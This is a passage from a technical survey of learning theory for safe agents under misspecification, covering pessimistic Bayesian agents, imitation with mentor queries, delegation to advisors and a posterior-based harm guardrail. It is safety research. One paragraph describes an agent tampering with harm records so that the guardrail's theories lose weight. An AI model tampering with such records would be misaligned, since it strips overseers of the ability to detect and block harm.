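Disagreement-based regression, the method of Amortila and colleagues, compares hypotheses in pairs. For each pair, it computes how much more squared error one hypothesis has than the other, using only the data points where their outputs differ by at least 3ε. It scores each hypothesis by its largest excess error against any other and chooses the one with the lowest score. In the example, *Spread* and *Concentrated* differ by only 0.01 on 99% of the data, so the method ignores those points. On the rest, they differ by much more than the 0.03 threshold, and the method chooses *Spread* because it has less squared error there.

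To see why this works in general, let h₀ be a hypothesis within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever another hypothesis differs from h₀ by at least 3ε, it is at least 2ε from the truth, while h₀ is at most ε away. With enough data, h₀ therefore loses to no other hypothesis and beats any that often differs from it by at least 3ε. The chosen hypothesis must then be within 3ε of h₀, and so within 4ε of the truth, on almost all the data. Its average squared error under the new distribution is at most 17ε² plus a term of order R ln|H|/n for n examples. In the example, 17ε² is 0.0017, compared with almost 0.01 for least squares. When R is below 17, the bound is no better than the worst case for least squares.

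More data now helps with rare inputs, though slowly. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem limits the fraction of the data where the error exceeds 4ε to about 377,000/n. If dangerous inputs make up 0.0001 of the data, n must reach 3.8 billion before this rules out the possibility that the error exceeds 0.04 on every one of them. For least squares, an average squared error of ε² only limits that fraction to 1/16, however large n is.

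Amortila and colleagues show how to choose the 3ε threshold from data when ε is unknown, but they know of no efficient way to run the method on large classes. The method also needs a hypothesis that is close everywhere. If the class contains only *Concentrated*, the best average error in the class is just as small, but a learner that must choose from the class has to choose *Concentrated*.

They apply the method to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed dataset. Here R measures the mismatch between the dataset and the state–action pairs visited by policies derived from the class. The loss from misspecification falls from order ε√R/(1−γ) to order ε/(1−γ), or from 1 to 0.1 when γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and R = 100, ignoring constants. The improvement requires the class to approximate both one good value function and the one-step update of every value function in the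 class. The result is consistent with the lower bounds that have a factor of √d, because those apply when the data cover every feature direction but not every input.

### Imitating long sequences

In imitation learning, an agent fits a policy to recorded sequences of a mentor's actions. Training a language model to predict the next token of a text is a special case. Small errors can accumulate, because one unusual action can put the agent in a situation that the recordings don't cover.

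*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the mentor's and the policy's distributions over whole sequences. For distributions p and q, this is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible sequences, and ε² is this distance for the best policy in the class. If ε² is 0.0001, that policy's expected score is at most 0.01 below the mentor's for any way of scoring sequences from 0 to 1. The distance already accounts for accumulating errors, because the agent's own policy generates the sequences, but it does not account for a change in the starting situations.

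The usual method chooses the policy with the lowest log loss, which is the sum over all steps of −ln of the probability that the policy gave to the mentor's action. If the mentor's policy is in the class of policies Π, the squared distance after n sequences is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where δ is the failure probability. This bound does not depend on the sequence length N. If the mentor's policy is not in the class, the squared distance can be of order N ln W · ε² even with unlimited data, where W is the largest ratio between the mentor's probability for an action and a policy's probability for it.

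The proof uses a class of two policies. In a version with N = 100 and W = 10, a car meets an emergency with probability 0.0001, fog with probability 0.023, and clear roads otherwise. The mentor brakes on all 100 steps in an emergency and drives on in fog and on clear roads.

- Policy A is perfect except in emergencies, where it brakes with a probability of only 1/10 at each step.
- Policy B is perfect except in fog, where it brakes on the first step with probability 1/5.

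Policy A departs from the mentor's behavior in about 0.01% of sequences, and policy B does so in 0.46%. But policy A incurs a log loss of ln 10 on each of the 100 steps of an emergency, so its average log loss is 0.023, compared with 0.005 for policy B. Minimizing log loss therefore selects policy B, even though it departs from the mentor's behavior 46 times as often.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, removes the factor of N. It compares policies in pairs by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole sequence, and converts this ratio to a number between −1 and 1, so no sequence can count for more than 1. Emergencies count against policy A by at most 0.0001 on average, while fog counts against policy B by about 0.0013, so the ρ-estimator selects A. In general, it achieves a squared distance of order ε² plus a sampling term.

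This is the wrong choice for safety, because policy A fails in every emergency, while policy B brakes needlessly in fog now and then. The distance measures how often two policies behave differently, not how much harm the difference does. The theorem does bound the overall chance of disaster. For a deterministic mentor, the agent's chance of disaster in an episode exceeds the mentor's by at most four times the squared distance. With ε² = 0.0001, this margin is 0.0004 for the best policy, but about 0.09 if the squared distance is N ln W = 230 times as large.

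The main obstacle to removing the factor of N is computation. The ρ-estimator must compare each policy with every other over whole sequences, which is impractical for a large class. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can lose a factor of order N even when given the mentor's exact policy, although the example that proves this has an ε² of only 2⁻ᴺ.

Rohatgi and colleagues then consider models in which a linear function of fixed features determines the next-token probabilities. Log loss is easy to minimize for these models. But under a standard cryptographic assumption about learning parities from noisy data, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor much below a power of N, though a factor such as √N remains possible.

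When there are only two possible tokens, the learner can partly avoid this by treating each block of K tokens as a unit. This reduces the factor to order N/K, but the running time grows exponentially with K. With N = 1,000 and K = 10, the factor falls from order 1,000 to order 100. Here K = N^(1/3), for which the running time is roughly e^(N^(2/3)), or e^100.

The hardness result does not cover learners that can see the mentor's probabilities as well as its actions, as when a small model learns from a large one. Mixing those probabilities into the log loss at each step removes the dependence on W, but not on N. Mixing them in at the level of whole sequences removes both dependences, but again no efficient algorithm is known.

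### When nothing in the class is close

Agnostic policy learning requires finding a policy whose value is within β of the best in a class Π. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) contrasts this with classification, where finite VC dimension is enough for agnostic learning and minimizing training error is nearly optimal. A class of a million classifiers needs on the order of ln(1,000,000)/β² examples, or about 1,400 for β = 0.1.

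Reinforcement learning has no such general result. With A actions, S states and episodes of N steps, the worst case requires on the order of

min(Aᴺ, |Π|, SA)/β²

samples, as Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) recall in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* The three quantities correspond to three crude strategies: acting at random and reweighting the results, trying every policy, and learning about every state separately. With two actions, 20 steps, a million policies and a very large number of states, the worst case is on the order of 100 million samples for β = 0.1.

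Some classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of Π as the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step, in any deterministic environment. Suppose each policy in Π takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. Each episode then contains at most one action 1, so the spanning capacity is at most N + 1, however many policies there are. If the agent can query a simulator at any state and action, the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to the spanning capacity. But many natural classes, such as linear policies, have exponentially large spanning capacity. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not always enough, and Jia and colleagues need a further condition on the class.

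Li organizes the problem around how the agent can access the environment, how widely its policies spread over the states, and what the class can represent. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) ask how much an agent gains from better access. They use block MDPs, in which a few hidden states each produce many observations, as one room can produce many camera images, and each observation can come from only one hidden state.

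| Access | What the agent can do | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Run policies from the start | Exponential in N |
| Local simulator | Also return to any observation it has already seen | Exponential in N |
| Generative model | Query any observation and action | Exponential in N |
| Exploratory resets | Start from a given distribution that covers what the policies visit | Exponential in N |
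| Hybrid resets | Combine exploratory resets with a local simulator | Polynomial |

The lower bounds use a combination lock. At each step one of two actions is correct, and a single wrong action sends the agent to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent rarely sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell whether it is still on the right path. Querying a generative model doesn't help, because observations from bad states vastly outnumber those from good ones. The lower bounds hold even if Π contains the optimal policy and every one-step improvement of its own policies. By contrast, Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a result showing that a local simulator is enough if the agent has a class of value functions that contains the optimal one and its policies do not spread too widely.

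Exploratory resets can place the agent in good states, but the counterexample adds decoy states that the agent can never reach from the normal start. The decoys have the same transitions as the good states but the opposite final reward. A reset leads to a good state with probability 1/4, a decoy with probability 1/4, and a bad state, where the reward is a coin flip, with probability 1/2. The correct sequence of actions then earns 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average, and so does every other fixed sequence. This argument works only if the optimal policy is outside Π. It is still unknown whether exploratory resets suffice when the optimal policy is in Π, although two standard algorithms fail in that case.

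With hybrid resets, the agent can return to the same observation near the end of an episode and try each action. It can use the rewards to tell good states from decoys, then work backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm builds a small MDP that predicts the value of every policy in Π to within the required accuracy, without learning the full environment. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the numbers of hidden states, actions and steps, in ln|Π| and 1/β, and in a measure of how well the resets cover the possible next observations.

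None of these guarantees treats rare disasters separately. If every policy in Π crashes in 5% of episodes, a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes meets the benchmark exactly. The tolerance β allows further error on top of that. In bounds proportional to 1/β², reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many samples. Hybrid resets require the agent to return to an earlier state after seeing what an action did, which is impossible after a real accident. In practice the agent has to learn in a simulator, and a simulator that is accurate only on average may be wrong about the situations that lead to accidents.

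## Bayesian pessimistic agents whose prior omits the true environment

A guarantee on average reward permits occasional disasters. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the stronger aim of avoiding disasters that nobody listed in advance, in a world that never resets. The proofs require the agent's prior to give the true environment a positive probability. If the prior omits it, even a very good substitute can drop out of the set of models the agent uses.

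### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models. For any history and action, each model assigns a probability to every next observation and reward. A model's weight is the probability that the agent assigns to that model. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It updates the weights of a set of mentor-models in the same way, but only on steps where the mentor acts.

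A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by weight and take them from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
2. Find the lowest value that each policy has under any of these models, and pick the policy whose lowest value is highest.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and compute what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world.
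4. Defer to the mentor if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two. A bold plan is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while a modest plan is worth 0.6 and 0.5. The agent prefers the modest plan because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.1. If the mentor's policy is worth 0.7 in the world drawn in step 3, the agent defers when the random margin is below 0.2. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 10%.

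The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and sometimes better. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Neither this guarantee nor the guarantee that deferrals become rare includes a rate. Regret bounds are impossible in general environments because some actions are traps, whose effects no later action can undo.

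The safety theorem concerns an event E that has not happened yet, such as some catastrophe. Write μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior weight. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where c_E is a constant that tends to be smaller for more complex events. For w(μ) = 0.001 and c_E = 0.01, a risk of at most 1% requires 1 − β = 10⁻⁷.

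The proof uses a "disaster twin", an environment that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The class must contain this twin, and c_E is the ratio of the twin's prior weight to w(μ). While the twin is among the models the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. Without being told what E is, the agent then prefers another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

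### The step that needs the true environment

The twin protects the agent only while its weight is large enough. Until E happens, the twin and μ make the same predictions, so the twin's weight stays at c_E times the weight of μ. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on the weight of μ that holds for the whole run.

Let ξ be the agent's overall forecast, the average of all the models' forecasts weighted by their current weights. When the agent observes x, the weight of μ changes by a factor of μ(x)/ξ(x), so its inverse changes by a factor of ξ(x)/μ(x). The expected value of this factor is

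Σ μ(x) · ξ(x)/μ(x) = Σ ξ(x) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the observations that can occur. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. By a standard inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability 1 − δ, the weight of μ therefore never falls below δ · w(μ). For w(μ) = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this lower limit is 10⁻⁵, however long the run lasts.

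The μ(x) in front cancels the μ(x) in the denominator only because the same distribution generates the data and appears in the class. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same lower limit and show that it is essentially the best possible in general.

### How long a nearby model stays in the set

Cohen and Hutter do not treat the case where the prior omits μ, but the calculation below adapts their argument to it.

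Let ν be the model nearest to μ. Here, ε measures the error in log-probabilities, so ν gives every observation that can occur at least e^(−ε) times its true probability, whatever the history. Over t steps, the probability that ν gives to the data is at least e^(−εt) times the true one. By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν after t steps is

w(ν) · ν(data)/ξ(data) ≥ w(ν) · e^(−εt) · μ(data)/ξ(data).

The ratio ξ(data)/μ(data) starts at 1 and is a supermartingale whether or not μ is in the class, because the data still come from μ. It therefore stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, at every step t,

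weight of ν ≥ w(ν) · δ · e^(−εt).

The models that the agent ignores have a total weight below 1 − β, so a model is sure to stay in the set while its weight exceeds 1 − β. The nearest model is therefore safe for about

(1/ε) · ln( w(ν)δ / (1−β) )

steps. With w(ν) = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and 1 − β = 10⁻⁸, this is about 6.9/ε.

| 1 − β | Steps for ε = 0.01 | Steps for ε = 0.001 | Steps for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
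| 10⁻⁸ | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 3,500 | 35,000 | 350,000 |

The number of steps covered grows only logarithmically as 1 − β shrinks. Covering a million steps with ε = 0.001 would take a 1 − β of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁰. An agent that pessimistic would consider practically every model and might never stop deferring to the mentor. In a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen doubts that it would be useful at a level of pessimism one could trust, even in the realizable case.

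The safety theorem requires the agent to keep the disaster twin of ν, whose prior weight is only c_E times that of ν. With c_E = 0.01, this shortens the horizon from 6.9/ε to 2.3/ε.

The agent can actually lose a good model, so the problem is not just a weakness of the bound. Suppose the class contains two models with equal prior weights, and one untried action is fatal.

- *Careful* correctly predicts that the action is fatal, but it also gives a probability of 0.001 per step to a power cut that never comes.
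- *Careless* predicts no power cuts, but it gives the fatal action the highest possible reward.

The true environment, which the class omits, has a fatal action and no power cuts. On every ordinary step, *Careful* assigns the observed outcome 0.999 times the probability that *Careless* does. The mentor never takes the fatal action, so no observation is ever evidence against *Careless*. With 1 − β = 10⁻⁸, *Careful* drops out of the set after about 18,400 steps, and the agent then takes the fatal action. The formula guarantees about 13,100 steps, which is fairly close to the actual figure.

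The horizon is much longer if ν's log-probability for every outcome is within ε of the true one, whether above or below. The errors then largely cancel, and the average loss per step is at most ε²/2 instead of ε. If we allow another 1% for bad luck, the horizon is about 3/ε² steps, or three million for ε = 0.001. *Careful* does not meet this condition, because it assigns positive probability to an impossible outcome.

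### Giving every model a disaster twin

Cohen and Hutter point out that their theorem holds for any class that contains, for each of its models, that model's disaster twin for the events of interest. Suppose *Careless* has a disaster twin too, with a hundredth of its weight. The two make the same predictions until someone takes the fatal action, so the twin's weight stays at about 0.01 while the weight of *Careful* falls toward zero. The agent therefore continues to avoid the action.

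For a finite class, the safety theorem therefore does not require realizability. Suppose there are 1,000 models, each with a twin of a hundredth of its weight. Some model always has a weight of about 1/1,000 or more, so its twin has a weight of about 10⁻⁵ or more, far above a 1 − β of 10⁻⁸. The agent therefore never causes E for the first time, however wrong the models are, as long as at least one of them gives a positive probability to everything that happens. This argument is also an extension of the paper, but it uses only steps from the original proof.

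The protection works because the agent avoids new things, including harmless ones, but it has limits. In an infinite class, the largest weight can shrink towards zero when the true environment is missing, and the twins' weights then shrink with it. The theorem also covers only actions that cause E immediately. In the forum post, Cohen notes that "taking an action that will eventually cause E with probability at least p" is also an event, but perhaps a much more complex one. The definition of this event refers to the true environment's probabilities, so a class that cannot represent the environment may be unable to represent the event either.

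The guarantees about value and deferral fail without realizability, even for a class with a single model. Suppose that model predicts a reward with probability 0.9 for some action, when the true probability is 0.2 and the mentor's policy earns 0.5. The model's weight stays at 1 whatever the agent observes, so the agent takes the bad action forever. It never defers, because the mentor's policy earns no more than this action under its model.

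### A disaster that the nearest model rules out

Unlike the log-probability condition, a bound on variation distance allows a model to assign zero probability to a possible event. Suppose a certain plan causes an explosion with probability 0.001 at each step. A model that rules out explosions and is otherwise accurate is within a variation distance of 0.001 of the truth.

This model gives each ordinary observation 1/0.999 times its true probability, so until an explosion occurs it predicts slightly better than the true environment would. If the class contained the true environment, the model's weight relative to it would grow by a factor of about 2.7 over 1,000 steps without an explosion. The chance of an explosion within 1,000 steps is 63%. The model's weight falls to zero only once the first explosion has happened, which is too late to avoid it.

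A common precaution is to make every model give a small probability to every outcome. If the model gives the explosion a probability of one in a million, its weight stays above zero, but a single explosion cuts it by a factor of 1,000, which is the whole margin between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ in the horizon calculation. The precaution also doesn't make the agent more careful beforehand, because a one-in-a-million risk hardly changes the value of the plan.

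### Prediction loss grows only additively

The same error does little harm to the agent's overall forecasts. Since ξ(data) is at least w(ν) · ν(data), the log loss of these forecasts exceeds that of the true environment by at most

ln(1/w(ν)) + εt.

This is graceful degradation with C = 1, because the first term is what the agent would incur if ν were the true environment and the second is the misspecification error summed over the run.

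With w(ν) = 0.001 and ε = 0.001, the excess loss after 100,000 steps is at most 107, or about 0.001 per step. The guaranteed weight of ν by then is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The agent forecasts well because it can rely on whichever models have predicted best so far. Its caution, however, depends on particular models staying above a fixed weight threshold, and the factor e^(−εt) eventually brings their guaranteed weight below it.

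### Where the posterior goes instead

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, for independent data and under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Cosma Shalizi extended this in 2009 to data where observations depend on earlier ones, again under conditions on the class and the prior. Roughly, a model's weight falls exponentially at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence per step and the smallest in the class.

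The posterior therefore moves towards the best predictor of the data the agent sees. In the example above, that is *Careless*, even though its mistake is the only one that matters.

If several models tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior need not settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a class in which only two models have positive prior weight. One gives heads a probability above 1/2, and the other gives tails that same probability. If the probabilities of heads are 0.6 and 0.4, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds is then a random walk that reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values infinitely often. A pessimistic agent with 1 − β = 10⁻⁸ drops one of the models whenever heads lead or trail by 46 or more, which typically first happens after a few thousand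 flips. If only one of the models includes a warning about some danger, the agent will drop that warning again and again, even though the model is as close to the truth as any in the class.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found worse behavior in simple regression problems. Their models assume the same amount of noise at every data point, while the real noise varies. The class contains a good regression curve, but as the data grow, the posterior keeps shifting to worse models with more parameters. A mixture of these models can predict well even though each one predicts badly. This matters for a pessimistic agent because it computes its worst case from individual models, not from the mixture.

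Their repair tempers the posterior by raising each likelihood to a power r below 1, chosen from the data. Tempering also slows the decay in the horizon calculation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of ν stays above w(ν) · δ · e^(−rεt), so r = 0.1 extends the horizon from 6.9/ε to 69/ε steps. But evidence against bad models also counts for only a tenth as much, so the agent has to defer for longer. Tempering would preserve *Careful* for ten times as long, but not permanently, because *Careless* still predicts better.

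Choosing a better prior does not always help. Daniil Ryabko's *Things Bayes Can't Do* (2016) shows that for some sets of predictors, a forecaster can do asymptotically as well as the best predictor in the set on any data, while every Bayesian mixture over the set has regret that grows linearly with time. In the realizable case, however, if some forecaster's error vanishes for every distribution in the set, then the error of some Bayesian mixture does too.

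### Imitating the mentor

An agent that only imitates its mentor does not need a model of the world. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) keeps a posterior over mentor policies and considers every policy whose weight is at least κ times the total weight of the policies ranked at or above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives that action, and queries the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if two policies give probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) to two actions, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and queries with probability 0.2.

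If the mentor's policy is in the class with prior weight w, it stays under consideration forever with probability at least 1 − κ/w. Cohen and colleagues also bound the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities by

A · κ⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions. In their toy example, an imitator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million candidate policies and κ = 10⁻¹⁴. It needed about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. If all the policies start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it says little about practical numbers of queries even under realizability.

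The paper's last theorem shows that if a bad event is extremely unlikely under the mentor, it is also unlikely under the imitator, but the bound is again very weak. For four actions, w = 0.001, κ = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, the bound is nontrivial only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about e^(−460,000,000).

Cohen and colleagues treat approximate realizability as out of scope. They concede that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that if the best approximation of the mentor rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator plausibly also produces them rarely.

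The horizon calculation partly supports this. The imitator updates its posterior only after queries, so the nearest policy loses weight with each query, not each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's weight stays above w · δ · e^(−εm) after m queries. While the policy is under consideration, the imitator never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the policy assigns to it. In the toy example, with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this protection lasts for about 1,400 queries, so a run with 487 queries would be well within the limit.

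Misspecification can also end the queries too early. Suppose the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the class contains only the policies that choose the first action with probability 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with probability 0.4 and queries with the remaining 0.2. With κ = 10⁻⁸, it drops one of the policies after about 2,100 queries on average, or roughly 10,600 steps. With only one policy left, no disagreement can trigger a query, so the imitator never queries again and takes one action 60% of the time forever. The posterior in the coin example of Bengio and colleagues swings back and forth because observations continue to arrive, but here they stop after the first large swing, so it is never reversed.

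### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives finite bounds for an agent that can delegate actions to an advisor in an environment with traps. Each of n hypotheses describes both an MDP and the advisor's behavior, and one of them is true. The advisor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with some minimum probability.

The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior at regular intervals and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action. If so, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. It permanently discards every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold κ.

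With discount factor γ and suitable settings, the regret is of order (1−γ)^(1/4) on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is 10,000 times smaller, so that the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the regret bound is ten times smaller and the delegation bound is ten times larger. In the proof outline, the probability of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most κ(n − 1), where n is the number of hypotheses. For n = 10 and κ = 0.001, this bound is 0.9%.

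If the prior omits the true environment, the weight of the nearest hypothesis may decay by a factor of e^(−ε) per step, as before. The agent's effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so ε must be of order 1 − γ or smaller, up to a logarithmic factor, to guarantee that the agent keeps the hypothesis that long. A discarded hypothesis cannot return, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent can readmit a model whose weight recovers. The agent may run out of hypotheses if all the remaining ones give zero probability to what it observes. Kosoy leaves the agent's behavior arbitrary in that case, because under realizability this can happen only after the agent has discarded the true environment.

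The safety check is more sensitive to small errors than the posterior is, because it tests whether a probability is exactly zero. Even an error of one in a billion can change the result. Suppose the true advisor never takes a fatal action, but every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor at least a one-in-a-billion chance of taking it. The action then passes the check, and the agent may take it. Kosoy's assumptions exclude hypotheses in which the advisor ever enters a trap, so a statistical model of the advisor that gives every action some positive probability would violate them.

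### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to build a guardrail that can block another agent's actions. Each theory in the class gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The guardrail takes the highest of these probabilities among the theories that pass the same weight test as in the imitation paper. If κ is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability 1 − δ this maximum is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every step.

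They tested guardrails on a simulated problem with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, in which the episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. A 99% guarantee for 1,024 equally likely rules requires κ to be below about 0.00001, which is in the overcautious range. The true rule was always among the candidates, so the experiment did not test misspecification.

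If the true theory is missing but the nearest theory ν is still under consideration, the true probability of harm is at most the guardrail's estimate plus ν's error on harm. An error of 0.001 would raise a limit of 0.01 to 0.011. This bound holds only while ν keeps enough weight. The system also may not observe harm, in which case a theory can predict all the data well and still be badly wrong about harm.

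For independent data, Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the theories that have the smallest KL divergence from it. The posterior then concentrates on those theories. However, the resulting bound limits the expected harm under those theories, not the harm that actually occurs. In the example with the fatal action, the theory with the smallest divergence is *Careless*, under which the expected harm is zero.

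A related problem arises if an agent can tamper with the records of harm. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. The two theories make the same predictions while recording works, so the data cannot separate them. Once recording fails, the data follow the second theory, and the first, which is the one people care about, may lose weight very quickly. With a small enough κ, both theories remain under consideration until the first failure, so the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

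Bengio and colleagues list ways to avoid assuming realizability among their open problems. One is to derive bounds from partial explanations, so that the prior need not include any one model that is correct about everything. Another is to correct for the errors of the neural network that would have to estimate the posterior in practice. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a later work by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, takes a different approach to solving the problem of a prior that omits the truth, presenting a framework meant to do so in which a hypothesis can be a set of distributions.

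## Asking for help when no policy in the class matches the mentor

A Bayesian agent has to compute a posterior from a prior that covers something like the true world. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) needs neither a prior nor a posterior. It has no model of the world, only a class Π of policies that the mentor might be following and a way to measure how similar two situations are. The guarantees assume that the mentor's policy is in Π, but most of the proof doesn't use this assumption, so we can work out what happens without it.

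### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x in n-dimensional space and either picks an action or queries the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of finishing all T steps without a catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

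This standard is much stricter than the usual one. An ordinary regret guarantee makes the average loss per step go to zero as T grows, but Plaut and colleagues want the total loss to go to zero. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 10,000 steps loses only 0.001 per step on average, but its chance of surviving the run is about 0.00005. The stricter standard is achievable because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start if the run is longer.

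The agent never observes payoffs, since the world reveals only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from queries, which show it the mentor's action for the current input. To say anything about other inputs, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action at x and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a there. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

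|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If L = 0.1 and the mentor answered a query at a distance of 0.01, copying that answer lowers the survival probability by at most 0.001. The assumption does not cover actions that the mentor did not take nearby.

### Why the agent needs both assumptions

Local generalization is not enough if the mentor's policy can be anything. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in this case, every algorithm whose query rate goes to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1, which means the agent almost certainly does not survive even though the mentor is certain to.

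The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and dips slightly in the middle, so neighboring sections can have different right actions without violating local generalization. A query in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose L = 1, and the agent makes 10,000 queries in 100 million steps. With a million sections, it has to guess in at least 99% of them. A wrong action lowers the payoff by 1 in 4 million on average, and half the guesses are wrong, so the losses add up to about 12 over the run. The agent's probability of survival is about four in a million.

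Without local generalization, restricting the class does not protect the agent either, even when the class contains the mentor's policy (realizability). Suppose Π contains the policies that take action 1 inside some interval and action 0 everywhere else. This class has a VC dimension of only 2. The payoff can then be 1 for matching the mentor and 0 otherwise, which makes the first mistake fatal. If the mentor takes action 1 in only one of the million sections, an agent that makes 10,000 queries has at most a 1% chance of finding that section. If it misses the section, it can keep taking action 0 and err when an input lands there, or try action 1 somewhere and almost certainly be wrong.

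### Hedge with queries

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues combines a familiarity check with Hedge, an online learning method that keeps a weight for each policy. It has two settings, a query probability p and a radius r. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. With probability p, query the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. If all the policies disagree, leave the weights alone.
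2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and note the action a that it proposes.
3. Among the stored queries, find the nearest one on which the mentor took action a. If it is more than r away, query the mentor and store the input with the answer.
4. If it is within r, take action a.

Hedge limits how often the agent proposes a wrong action, and the check limits how bad a wrong action can be. The agent takes a only if the mentor took a at an input within r, so by local generalization the cost is at most L·r. When the factors of a product lie between 0 and 1, lowering them reduces the product by at most the sum of the reductions. Therefore

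regret ≤ L · r · (number of wrong proposals).

For a class of N policies that includes the mentor's, the expected number of wrong proposals is at most 2 ln N / p². For an infinite class, the agent runs Hedge on a finite approximation of the class. This works if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily on any small region.

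Plaut and colleagues set r = T^(−2/(2n+1)) and p = 1/√(rⁿT). With a class of dimension d, the regret is then of order

d · L · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · ln T,

and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithm and a factor for the size of the input region. The regret and the query rate both go to zero, but slowly. With n = 3, L = 0.1 and 1,000 policies, the regret bound is 0.1 for 100 million steps and reaches 0.01 only at about 10¹⁵ steps. In a run of 100 million steps, the agent makes about 27 million random queries, before counting those from the familiarity check.

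### A mentor outside the class

Plaut and colleagues do not treat a mentor whose policy is missing from Π, but the calculation below adapts their proof to that case.

Let D be the expected number of steps on which the best policy in Π disagrees with the mentor. As a rate, the misspecification error is ε = D/T. The proof uses realizability in only one place. The Hedge bound compares the agent with the best policy in the class, whatever its errors, and Plaut and colleagues set those errors to zero because the mentor's policy is in Π. Without that step,

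wrong proposals ≤ 2 ln N / p² + D.

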